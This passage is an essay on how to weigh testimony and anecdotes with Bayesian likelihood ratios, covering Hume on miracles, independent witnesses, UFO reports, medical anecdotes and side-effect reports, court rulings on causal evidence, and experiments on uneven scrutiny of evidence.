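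Earman thinks Hume's maxim is empty. On his reading, it means only that testimony cannot make a miracle credible unless it makes the miracle more likely than not, which nobody would deny. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls Earman's attack "abusive and merciless" and finds a real insight in Hume's argument, which is that a listener must consider how common the reported event is. Many people forget this when they test positive for a very rare disease on a fairly accurate medical test. Most positive results for such a disease can be false, for the same reason that most reports of a white ball are.

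The prior odds of a miracle are harder to estimate. Hume says that nobody has ever seen a dead man come to life. A Christian can agree that the dead normally stay dead, since the resurrection of Jesus would not be a miracle otherwise, and still believe that God made an exception. Counting ordinary deaths does not settle whether he did. Millican thinks a better reason for doubt is that, after centuries of reported miracles from many religions, none has clearly survived careful examination.

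However low the prior odds are, they should not be zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Hume describes an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe that water could turn solid, and says that the prince reasoned justly. But if the prince had treated his uniform experience as conclusive, no number of travellers could have corrected him. Earman points out that the prince must have seen steam turn to water and molten metal harden, so he had some reason to think that water might also change in the cold. Appeal courts come close to using a prior of zero when they reject testimony as inherently improbable, which they do only if it could not be true.

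### When several witnesses agree

The best way to overcome very low prior odds is to find more witnesses. Suppose several people look at the ball separately, each is right 99 per cent of the time, and all say it is white. If their mistakes are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

| Witnesses who say the ball is white | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that it is white |
|---|---|---|
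| 1 | 99 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1% |
| 3 | 970,299 | 49% |
| 4 | about 96 million | 99% |

The English mathematician Charles Babbage used this kind of reasoning against Hume in 1838. He argued that if witnesses are independent and tell the truth more often than not, enough of them can always outweigh the improbability of a miracle. Earman shows that the witnesses can be even less reliable than Babbage required, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Suppose each witness says "white" 70 per cent of the time when the ball is white and 60 per cent of the time when it is black. Each report is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, but if 90 such witnesses all said "white", the ball would be slightly more likely to be white than black. If the two percentages were equal, the reports would provide no evidence, however many witnesses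 there were.

Witnesses are independent here if, once the colour of the ball is fixed, one witness's mistake does not make another's more likely. Good witnesses still tend to agree, because they are looking at the same ball. In practice, witnesses often fail to be independent. Suppose a reflection makes a black ball look white to everyone in the room once in every 1,000 draws, and the witnesses make the rest of their mistakes separately. Each witness is still right 99 per cent of the time, but the chance that all four wrongly call a black ball white rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. If all four say the ball is white, the probability that it is white is then only about 0.1 per cent, and no number of further witnesses in the same room could raise it much above that.

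Collusion weakens testimony even more. If one witness announces a colour and the other three repeat it, the four reports together have the weight of one, and the chance that the ball is white falls back to about 1 in 10,000. This can happen even when the witnesses are honest, as the experiments on memory conformity showed.

Hume accepted that many witnesses could establish some extraordinary events. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers from every country brought back the same story, he thought philosophers should believe it. But if the royal physicians, the court and Parliament all said that Queen Elizabeth had died, lain buried for a month and returned to rule for three more years, he would suspect a trick. Treating the two cases differently is partly reasonable, because a court can arrange a fraud much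 more easily than all the nations of the world. But Hume went further and said he would not have "the least inclination" to believe in the queen's return. Taken literally, this would leave him in the same position as the Indian prince who refused to believe reports of frost.

Earman faces a similar problem with the many people who say that aliens have abducted them. He does not believe them, and he asks what could justify his doubt. He does not want to abandon Bayes' theorem or give the claim a prior probability of zero. An extremely low prior would not be enough either, since he would still doubt the story if hundreds of millions of people told it. He therefore doubts that the witnesses are independent and even minimally reliable. Many draw similar pictures of their captors and describe similar medical examinations. Earman takes this as evidence that they have seen the same stories in the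 media, although believers might count the similarities in their favour. He admits that this is a personal opinion, which only research on the witnesses could confirm, and says that pieces of a flying saucer would sway him.

In Bohlander's imaginary case, Amy and the other Amish children are unlikely to have copied each other or drawn on media stories. They could still have made the same mistake, because several children in different fields can all misjudge the same silver balloon.

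### Attempted murder and alien visitors

Hanson's comparison between UFOs and attempted murder depends heavily on prior probabilities. He estimates a prior probability of at least one in 10,000 that aliens are responsible for the hardest UFO cases, and less than one in a trillion for a particular murder attempt in a given hour. Because the alien claim starts out far more probable, he argues that the kind of evidence that is enough to convict should also be enough to decide whether some UFOs are alien.

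The figure for aliens comes from four steps, each of which Hanson gives at least a one in ten chance if the earlier ones are true. First, life spread to Earth from elsewhere when the Sun was still among the stars it formed with. Second, one of those other stars produced an advanced civilisation that lasted. Third, that civilisation chose not to spread visibly through space, and came here to stop us from doing so. Fourth, while it waits, it lets people glimpse its craft but avoids open contact. The last step is the easiest to dispute. Nobody knows what aliens would want, so they might behave in a great many ways, and this peculiar one may deserve much less than a one in ten chance.

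But even if Hanson's prior is right, the comparison with murder is misleading. An accusation of attempted murder resembles the report of a numbered ball. There are a huge number of combinations of attacker, victim and hour, each very unlikely, but a false accuser also has to name one of them. Suppose there is one false accusation for every ten true ones, and both kinds are spread across the combinations in the same way. Each accusation is then about 91 per cent likely to be true, however many people and hours there are. In real life, false accusations are spread less evenly, because someone with a grudge is likely to accuse a particular enemy. This is the same problem as the witness with a bet on one number, and it is why a court needs to know about the grudge.

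A report of an alien craft is more like a report of the white ball. An aircraft, a planet, a balloon or a hoax can lead to the same report, and official inquiries have traced many sightings to ordinary causes. If one witness's report had a likelihood ratio of 99, a generous figure, it would raise Hanson's prior of one in 10,000 to only about 1 per cent. The accusation of murder started with a prior at least 100 million times lower than Hanson's but became far more probable than the alien craft.

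Hanson would probably reply that the cases hardest to explain have several witnesses, and sometimes photographs or radar records. Starting from his prior, two independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 99 would bring the odds to about even, and three would make alien visitors about 99 per cent likely. A sceptic who thought Hanson's prior was 100 times too high would need only one more report of the same quality to reach about the same odds. The disagreement about the prior therefore matters less than whether the reports are independent and whether their likelihood ratios are anywhere near 99.

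Radar and eyesight usually go wrong for different reasons, so if a radar operator and a pilot both report an object in the same place, there was probably something there. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the operator told the pilot where to look. It also does little to show that the object came from another planet, because a large balloon might also appear on radar and be visible to the pilot. The likelihood ratio can therefore be very high for "there was an object" but close to 1 for "the object was alien".

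Hanson's supporters could also combine reports from different places. Earman proves that two witnesses to different miracles can make it more likely that at least one miracle happened than either witness could alone. His proof requires that the witnesses are independent and minimally reliable, and that one miracle would make the other more likely. Alien visits would plausibly meet the last condition, since aliens who came once might well come again. But people choose the cases that are hardest to explain from a very large number of reports. Hanson estimates more than 100,000 sightings since 1940, of which at least 1,000 are dramatic and hard to explain. If ordinary mistakes and hoaxes produced a case that puzzling once in every 100 sightings, there would be about 1,000 such cases even if no alien had ever come here.

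Hanson lists four explanations for the dramatic UFO cases: mistakes, hoaxes, secret groups on Earth and visitors from beyond it. He thinks mistakes can account for only a modest fraction, because most would have to involve gross incompetence, and he suggests that anyone who has looked at the cases and disagrees should "pay more attention". The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, criticises Hanson for saying almost nothing about the possibility of mistakes and finds no argument in what he does say. Thorstad also asks why Hanson takes UFOs seriously but not ghosts, witches or Bigfoot. Hanson answers that he has looked at the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies and that it seems much worse.

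The criticism is fair, because the calculation depends on how often mistakes occur. It does not refute Hanson's prior, which he argued for separately. Hanson acknowledges that a full analysis needs eight numbers, a prior and a likelihood for each of the four explanations, and claims expertise on only one. The comparison with attempted murder cannot supply the other seven. Someone would have to examine particular cases and estimate how often mistakes and hoaxes lead to reports like those, as Hanson asks sceptics to do.

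### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

Thorstad judges Hanson by the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea is much older. Peter Annet, who attacked the resurrection story in the 1740s, wrote that "a history of an extraordinary uncommon kind should have more than common proof". Earman calls this a platitude because even defenders of miracles at the time agreed that miracles needed very strong evidence.

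Bohlander says that the maxim has "no intrinsic logic" and merely expresses scientists' preference for instruments over witnesses.

Bayes' theorem supplies the logic that Bohlander says is missing. The likelihood ratio a claim needs is the target odds divided by the prior odds. To reach 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, the claim that Gray took the company car needed a ratio of 171 when ten people had keys. The claim that the ball is white needs a ratio of about 19 million. Being equally sure of both claims therefore requires much stronger evidence for the white ball, regardless of any preference for instruments.

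However, the theorem does not require any particular kind of evidence. Extraordinary evidence here means evidence that would be extremely unlikely if the claim were false, and it can look ordinary. Four independent witnesses to the white ball provide it, with a combined ratio of 96 million. So does the single witness who reads out the number 483,216, with a ratio of 99 million. Bohlander is right to object to using the maxim to exclude all testimony, because the theorem includes no such rule.

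Skeptic's *What Would Falsify Belief in Aliens?* comes close to adding this rule. It uses the maxim to argue that the biggest discovery in human history cannot rest on eyewitnesses, grainy videos and blurry photographs alone. That is too strong as a principle, because enough independent witnesses could in theory establish almost anything. Millican imagines the stars moving to spell out a sentence from the Gospel of John, and ships bringing separate reports of it to England from every inhabited land. He thinks this could be convincing proof of a miracle. *Skeptic*'s argument is more reasonable as a judgment about the existing evidence for aliens. Blurred pictures and distant sightings both leave out the details that would distinguish a spacecraft from a balloon, so collecting more of them does little to rule out a shared mistake.

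In *Supporting the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2025), written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Bohlander accepts that people are in many cases right to dismiss accounts of alien encounters as imagination, mental illness or hoaxes. But he says a significant number of cases fit none of these categories. Some cases would remain unexplained even if there were no aliens, because some mistakes leave too little information for anyone to identify them later. The unexplained cases therefore support Bohlander only if they are more numerous, or stranger, than mistakes and hoaxes would be likely to produce.

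People also use the word "extraordinary" for claims that are unpopular or new, not only for improbable ones. According to Thorstad's essay, the software developer Hal Finney took the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to mean that anyone who departs from the majority view needs a high degree of justification. That is sensible when the majority knows the subject well, because its opinion is then evidence. But when most people have never looked into a question, their finding an answer strange is weak evidence about its prior odds. Hanson believes this has happened with aliens, whose presence on Earth would not break any known law of nature.

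Bohlander makes a similar point about novelty with the example of Native American scouts who first saw European ships. Their reports of huge boats full of men with iron hats and sticks that spewed fire were true, but must have sounded incredible to people who had never seen such things. Bohlander concludes that the novelty of a claim is no reason to doubt it. But the listeners had to judge the report by what they knew at the time, including that scouts sometimes exaggerate. It would have been reasonable to doubt the first scout and send three more to the shore by different paths to check his report.

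## Why science and medicine discount personal accounts

A scout who reports strange ships makes a claim about one event, which three more scouts can settle. People often tell medical stories to support a much wider claim, such as that a treatment works, and confirming that the story is true helps less than one might expect. A writer for Science-Based Medicine once asked a naturopath, a practitioner who favours natural remedies, why she kept prescribing homeopathic medicines when the clinical evidence was against them. She replied, "Because I have seen it work in my practice."

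A practitioner who says her remedy works is probably sincere, and her patients may well have got better. But she saw only that they took the remedy and then improved. To know that the remedy helped, she would also have to see how the same patients would have done without it, which nobody can do. A patient's statement that "I took the drops on Monday and my cold had gone by Friday" can be true, and a court could accept it on the patient's word. But it is very weak evidence that the drops cure colds, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because patients would say much the same if the drops were water.

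### Why people get better on a useless remedy

Many illnesses go away on their own. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) compares a treatment's effect to a signal that doctors have to pick out from background noise, which is the course the illness would take without treatment. People recover from colds anyway, so recovering after taking drops is very little evidence that the drops helped. A port-wine stain, a red birthmark, stays much the same for years, so even slow fading after laser treatment is evidence that the laser worked. Treatments for eczema and depression are harder to judge because these conditions get better and worse unpredictably.

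People can also seem to improve when their illness is not improving. Suppose a woman's back pain averages 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, but is 2 on some days and 8 on others. She buys a remedy on a day when the pain is 8, and on a typical day two weeks later it is about 5. She can truthfully say that her pain has dropped by three points since she started the remedy. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one.

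The placebo response is an improvement that comes from receiving a treatment and expecting it to help, whatever the treatment contains. A patient who credits the remedy may be partly right, since taking it did make her feel better, but a sugar pill would have worked as well. A writer for the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2013) also points to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits one's expectations, which leads a patient who trusts the remedy to remember the good days.

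Coincidence matters most for side effects. If a million people start a new pill, and one person in 10,000 gets a rash on any given day for unrelated reasons, about 100 of them will have a rash the day after their first dose even if the pill is harmless. All 100 have reason to suspect the pill, because they rarely get rashes. The manufacturer, who knows how many people took it, should expect about 100 complaints.

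Finally, people talk about successes more than failures. Those whose pain has gone recommend the remedy to friends, while those still in pain usually try something else without telling anyone. Glasziou and colleagues warn that doctors, too, are more likely to notice and report cases that went well.

### Ten thousand customers

If 10,000 people with back pain drink a herbal tea that does nothing for it, and 60 per cent of them would have felt much better within two weeks anyway, 6,000 customers can truthfully say that they drank the tea and got better. If one in ten of them writes a review, but only one in a hundred of the 4,000 disappointed customers does, the seller receives 600 favourable reviews and 40 unfavourable ones.

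The reviews would look similar if the tea worked, or if it slowed recovery.

| Effect of the tea | Customers who feel much better | Favourable reviews | Unfavourable reviews | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 7,000 | 700 | 30 | 96% |
| Does nothing | 6,000 | 600 | 40 | 94% |
| Slows recovery | 4,000 | 400 | 60 | 87% |

Even a tea that made 2,000 people worse off would have hundreds of grateful customers and a high rating. One customer's recovery is only weak evidence that the tea helps, because it is about 1.17 times as likely if the tea helps (70%) as if it does nothing (60%). Weak evidence can add up, as it did with the many poor witnesses to the white ball, and 7,000 recoveries when 6,000 were expected would be overwhelming evidence. But someone reading the reviews doesn't know how many people drank the tea, or how many would have recovered without it.

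A randomised trial provides both numbers. Researchers give the tea to 5,000 people chosen at random and a harmless imitation to the other 5,000, without telling anyone which they received. They then ask everyone how they feel, including people who would never have written a review. Natural recovery, regression to the mean and the placebo response should affect both groups about equally. If the tea does nothing, about 3,000 people in each group will feel much better, and chance alone will seldom make the groups differ by more than 100. If the tea helps as much as in the table, the difference will be about 500.

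Researchers testing a treatment for back pain still have to take each person's word about his back, but they don't treat any one person's account as a substitute for comparing groups. Even a trial with 10,000 perfectly honest and observant participants would need a second group for comparison. Sceptics who call anecdotes worthless because people are unreliable are therefore giving the wrong reason.

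### When one case is enough

Some single cases are convincing because the usual alternative explanations don't fit. Glasziou and colleagues describe a child who came to a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested a technique called the mother's kiss, in which the mother closes the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out within seconds.

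If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds and then moved in the one period when the mother blew. The chance of this being a coincidence is about 1 in 720. Glasziou and colleagues also compared the rates of removal with and without the kiss, counting half a removal in the two hours of waiting to avoid dividing by zero. This made the rate with the kiss 1,440 times the rate without it (1 ÷ (0.5/720)). They accept that this is probably too high, since people tend to tell others about a kiss that worked, so they also looked for a larger group of cases. The technique had worked in 15 of 19 children, which they considered enough to recommend it without a trial.

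Glasziou and colleagues suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, provided that chance is also an unlikely explanation. A port-wine stain that has not changed for ten years and improves within three months of laser treatment gives a ratio of about 80. Studies without randomisation misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, which had ratios of around 2. The cut-off of 10 is a matter of judgment, as they say, but the principle explains why nobody demanded a randomised trial of stitches for large wounds.

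A report of a side effect can be convincing if the symptom stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when she starts again, which doctors call a positive rechallenge. If she has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a rash on any given day for other reasons, and she restarts the drug twice, the chance that a rash appears by coincidence on both days is 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the two days are unrelated and that dread of the drug doesn't bring on the symptoms. A doctor can check for the effect of dread by sometimes giving her a dummy pill without telling her when. But no doctor should restart a drug that has nearly killed the patient.

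Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some cases need no rechallenge, which means giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. A laboratory may find that a patient's urinary stone consists almost entirely of the drug she was taking. An injury may appear exactly where the drug touched the body, such as mouth ulcers from aspirin held against the gum. Doctors may reproduce a reaction to sunlight by putting the drug on a patch of skin and shining ultraviolet light on it, with other patches for comparison. Or the germ that infected a patient may match one in the batch of medicine she received. Aronson and Hauben compare these cases to crimes in which the police catch the suspect in the act or find his DNA all over the scene.

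In such cases the patient's word mainly establishes that she took the drug, and most of the other evidence comes from laboratory tests on the stone or the germ. These cases also support only one type of general claim. A single stone made of the drug proves that the drug *can* form stones, but finding out whether this happens to one patient in a hundred or one in a million requires counting cases. Aronson and Hauben agree that measuring the risk would need further studies.

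### What became of first reports of side effects

Few first reports of side effects provide evidence as clear as a stone made of the drug, yet doctors would miss important dangers if they ignored the rest. In *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, Venning (1983) traced how doctors discovered 18 important side effects and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. Venning studied only side effects that had turned out to be real, so this does not show that most anecdotes are right.

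Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up 47 anecdotal first reports of suspected side effects published in four leading medical journals in 1963. He judged 28 of them convincing on the evidence the doctors had given at the time, for example because the patient had collapsed immediately after an injection or had reacted again when given the drug a second time. The other 19 needed confirmation. Eighteen years later, other evidence had confirmed seven of these and left 12 unconfirmed.

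By Venning's count, 35 of the 47 reports were right, or about three-quarters. But he classed 28 of those as convincing on his own judgment, without requiring a later study to back them up. Of the 19 doubtful reports, which are the ones a sceptic would want to know about, only 7 were right. Some of the other 12 may have been true reactions so rare that nobody reported another. Others concerned common complaints. For example, doctors kept reporting hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill, but Venning did not count the extra reports as confirmation because many women lose hair anyway.

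One of the seven reports that proved right said that the pill could cause heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to support it, and doctors did not generally accept it until better studies came out 13 years after the report. Dismissing anecdotes is a sensible general rule, but anyone who applied it to this report would have been wrong about a serious risk.

Often nobody checks whether a personal account is correct. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Loke and others followed up 63 published case reports of suspected drug reactions. After almost six years, 52 of the suspected reactions had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three. Most of the reports had therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

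### How regulators use the reports

Drug regulators now collect millions of such accounts. Doctors, pharmacists and patients report anything bad that happened after a person took a medicine, and the World Health Organization combines the reports from about 150 countries in one database. The organisers want people to report an event even if they doubt that the drug caused it, because otherwise nobody would find unexpected side effects. As Loke and colleagues point out, this also fills the database with events that have nothing to do with the drug.

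An assessor can examine each report separately, using the scale described in *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*. If the timing is reasonable, the link between the vaccine and the event is "possible" when the patient's disease or another drug could also explain the event, and "probable" when neither could.

Analysts also look for patterns across the whole database. If 40 of the 2,000 reports about a drug (2 per cent) mention hair loss, compared with only 0.5 per cent of the reports about other drugs, analysts call this fourfold difference a signal. They can't work out the drug's risk from it because they don't know how many people took the drug, and the disease itself may be making hair fall out. Anyone with an internet connection can also run hundreds of these comparisons in an afternoon. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of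 a false alarm, 200 comparisons will produce about ten false alarms.

Loke and colleagues found 56 new signals for 24 drugs in papers published between 2017 and 2021. None had been confirmed by June 2023. One later study looked at miscarriage and antiviral drugs and found no link. Some of the signals were less than two years old, which left little time to test them, but other scientists had cited the original papers without testing their claims.

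Regulators sometimes act before a test has settled the question. According to HBW Insight (2011), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of non-prescription drugs to add a warning once there is reasonable evidence linking a drug with a serious hazard, even if nobody has proved that the drug causes it. An unnecessary warning may put some people off a useful medicine, but a missing one may lead to deaths, so a warning should need less evidence than a ban.

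The same reasoning helps with an accusation of hypocrisy that Ernst quotes in *When it comes to patient safety, anecdotes are often all we have*. A chiropractor complained that Ernst took anecdotes seriously when they suggested that chiropractic causes strokes, but not when they suggested that it helps children. There are two good reasons for the difference. Children's ailments often clear up without treatment, whereas strokes are rare in healthy young adults, so a stroke soon after treatment is harder to attribute to chance. Also, investigating a possible stroke risk requires much weaker evidence than recommending a therapy. Still, the stroke stories don't prove that chiropractic causes strokes. A torn artery in the neck can cause neck pain before it causes a stroke, so some patients may have gone to the chiropractor because of an injury they already had.

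### How courts treat claims about causes

Judges separate particular claims from general ones in much the same way. If a man says a chemical gave him cancer, a US court will usually ask first whether the chemical can cause that cancer in people, and then whether it caused his. He can describe from personal knowledge how he was exposed to the chemical, but he needs experts to address the general question, and they need evidence beyond their own opinion.

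In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to make sure that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. A judge can consider, for example, whether anyone has tested the theory, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether other scientists accept it. The decision replaced an older test based only on general acceptance. An eyewitness can tell the jury what she saw without first passing a comparable check of her reliability.

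In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia who often had to put his hands and arms into the cooling fluid of electrical transformers. Some of the fluid contained PCBs, a group of hazardous chemicals that Congress had largely banned. He developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts said that PCBs had helped bring on the disease.

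The trial judge thought a jury could reasonably decide whether Joiner had been exposed to PCBs, but he refused to let the experts testify that PCBs had contributed to Joiner's cancer. The experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs developed a different cancer. They also cited four studies of people. In two, researchers found more lung cancer deaths than expected among workers exposed to PCBs but were unwilling to blame the chemicals. The third concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil. The Supreme Court held that the judge could exclude the experts' testimony because nothing required him to admit an opinion linked to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", which means the expert's bare say-so.

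Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with part of the decision because he thought scientists can reasonably draw a conclusion from all the studies together even if no single study would support it. He was right about the principle, but these four studies probably could not support the experts' conclusion, because two of them did not isolate the effect of PCBs. The experts had qualifications and swore an oath, yet the jury never heard their opinion on the cause, which is evidence against the idea that courts believe whatever a sincere person tells them.

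The U.S. Supreme Court took a more generous view of anecdotes in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), where the question was whether a company should have told investors about them. Some users of the company's cold remedy, Zicam, blamed it for the loss of their sense of smell, and investors sued because the company had not told them about these complaints. The company answered that there were too few complaints to be statistically significant, meaning too few to make chance an unlikely explanation. At the Supreme Court hearing, its lawyer said that all drug companies receive "anecdotal hearsay reports" almost every day.

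The justices unanimously let the investors' case proceed. They refused to make statistical significance a fixed requirement, but said the mere existence of complaints would not be enough. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs* lists the additional facts in this case: three medical professionals had allegedly told the company about more than ten patients, and Zicam accounted for most of its sales. The company had also issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared the product, but it had done no such studies, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

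The investors had to show that a reasonable investor would have wanted to know about the complaints, not that Zicam destroys the sense of smell. A reasonable investor plainly would have wanted to know, since a 20 per cent chance that the main product is dangerous can ruin a company. A user who sued over her own loss of smell would have faced the *Daubert* test, and the same ten patients might not have been enough to pass it.

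### Scientists also take each other's word

Scientists depend on testimony as much as anyone. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a 99-author physics paper about short-lived particles. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it put in another 60. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a particular number in the paper. Hardwig says other scientists seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and "something seems fishy about it".

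Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reason to believe something without having evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that somebody else does. If evidence is defined by likelihood ratios, though, that other person's word is itself evidence. Either way, hardly any physicist could personally check most of what physicists know, which fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's definition of science as what people can test for themselves.

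Modern science has depended on personal testimony from the start. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, often translated as "on no man's word". But in *A Social History of Truth*, which the historian Keith Thomas reviewed in the *London Review of Books*, Steven Shapin argues that the Society's members relied heavily on one another's word. They trusted gentlemen in particular, because a gentleman had the money to be independent and might have to fight a duel if called a liar. When the Dutch draper Antoni van Leeuwenhoek said he had seen tiny animals swimming in pond water, he got eight respectable people, mostly clergymen and lawyers, to vouch for him. A reader of the *Review* objected that the motto, which comes from the poet Horace, only means refusing to swear loyalty to any master's doctrine. If so, members could follow it and still take a colleague's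 word.

Shapin's best-known example of snobbery may have another explanation. The chemist Robert Boyle wanted to know whether deep water presses on things. Divers told him that they had felt no extra weight, while a mathematician reported that pewter bottles lowered into the sea came up crushed. Boyle believed the mathematician, and Shapin sees this as a gentleman's contempt for common people. Thomas replies that Boyle gave sensible reasons and was right. The divers may also have been right about what they felt, since water pushes on a body from every side. If they made a mistake, it was to draw a general conclusion about water from a sensation they had reported accurately.

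Tyson's remark that eyewitness testimony is among the lowest forms of evidence at a scientific conference therefore needs a qualification. Every speaker at the conference testifies about what she did and what her instruments recorded. Her colleagues believe her partly because they know her training and reputation, as Boyle's friends knew his. But she usually reports and compares many observations, and she has described her method so that a rival who suspects a mistake can try it. A caller who saw a light over his house has no set of observations to compare and no method for others to try, even if he is just as honest.

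### Why anecdotes persuade people

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers on whether stories or statistics persuade people more. Stories had more influence when people were emotionally involved, such as when the subject was their own health or a severe threat. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild or concerned somebody else. A University of Texas at Arlington press release, *UTA study* (Booth, 2020), announced that people in a crisis trust feelings over facts, but omitted the finding about when statistics have more influence.

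It is sometimes reasonable to be moved by a story, because a detailed account of a strange reaction may contain information that no statistic yet includes. But it is a mistake to be swayed by one of 600 favourable reviews of a tea when there are statistics from a trial with 10,000 people. Somebody choosing a treatment is usually worried about his own health, and Freling and colleagues found stories most persuasive in those circumstances.

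Memory may make the problem worse. In *Stories, statistics, and memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) report that people recall stories more easily than statistics. A person could therefore weigh a clinical trial properly on the day he reads about it, but a month later remember only his neighbour's recovery.

Anecdotes and memorable patients can sway doctors too. A doctor who has watched a patient nearly die after taking a drug may avoid prescribing it for years, even though the drug may not have caused the reaction, or may cause it so rarely that it saves far more people than it harms. She would do more good by reporting the case to the regulator, which can compare it with other cases.

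## Telling a justified difference in standards from a biased one

A doctor may stop prescribing a drug after one frightening case, yet tell a patient that one recovery on herbal tea proves nothing. She may have good reasons for treating the two stories differently, or she may just be biased against herbal tea. In his 2014 Slate Star Codex essay *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander uses the term "isolated demand for rigour" for a strict rule that people apply only where it suits them.

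Alexander's main example is the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step in the same river twice, because everything is always changing. Alexander imagines him as a cattle thief in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that the cow has changed since the rancher bought it, so it is a different cow and the rancher has no claim to it. Yet when he puts his profits in the bank, he expects to get them back. If he applied his theory fairly, he couldn't own anything either.

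Alexander's scientific example is an official who dislikes the minimum wage. Economists find that it helps the economy, with a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20. The official asks them to meet a stricter threshold of one time in 100. When they do, he asks for a randomised trial, and when they manage to run one, he worries about unpublished studies. Each request is reasonable. Then somebody finds a slight trend the other way in six restaurants in Ohio, too weak to rule out chance, and the official declares the matter settled. Nobody could have detected his bias from the requests alone, so Alexander recommends asking whether a person would apply the same argument to everything else.

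### An inconsistency can be fixed in two ways

Showing that someone applies two different standards doesn't show which one is right. Parapsychologists study claimed psychic abilities such as telepathy, which they call psi. Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, complains that sceptics hold psi to a different standard without making clear what it is. A reader who agrees might decide to judge psi experiments like any others. In Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014), Alexander instead faults the usual standards of science. He observes that parapsychologists produce evidence for psychic powers about as easily as other scientists produce evidence for ordinary things. Since he thinks psychic powers don't exist, he concludes that those standards let through a lot of false results.

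If courts and scientists really do treat equally good testimony differently, courts could resolve the inconsistency by giving it less weight, or scientists could by giving it more.

A critic who applies an unfair standard may still have a valid objection. *Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor* gives the example of the Bates method, a set of exercises that supposedly improve eyesight. Critics make the strong objection that there is no good evidence that training can change how the eye bends light. They also object that people who use the method might neglect conventional eye care or drive without their glasses. These objections are weak because similar ones apply to glasses, which people sometimes forget to wear and which might lead them to put off laser surgery. The essay argues that the weak objections do harm, because a reader who notices their weakness may stop trusting the strong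 one. Sceptics about UFO witnesses run the same risk when they say that human memory is worthless, since they rely on their own memory whenever they give directions.

### Experiments on uneven scrutiny

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose 48 Stanford students with strong views on the death penalty, half of them in favour. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, and the psychologists varied which method went with which finding. The students then rated how well each study was done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people.

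| Who rated the studies | Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | Study finding that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, repeat | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Both times, each side thought the study it agreed with was better. Lord and his colleagues also reported that reading the mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart, which became the more famous finding but is much weaker. Every student in 1979 read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise found that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often. People can therefore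 rate a study they dislike as worse and still learn from it.

Uneven scrutiny can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts two experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. In one, people put saliva on a strip of paper to test themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those who hoped for green stared at it for much longer before accepting the result. In the other experiment, people turned over cards with unflattering information about a student's intelligence. They stopped quickly if they disliked the student, but kept going if they liked him.

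The saliva test result does not prove bias by itself. People who feel well have some reason to doubt a test that says they are ill, and may want to be sure before they worry. The result with the cards is harder to justify, because liking someone is not evidence of their intelligence.

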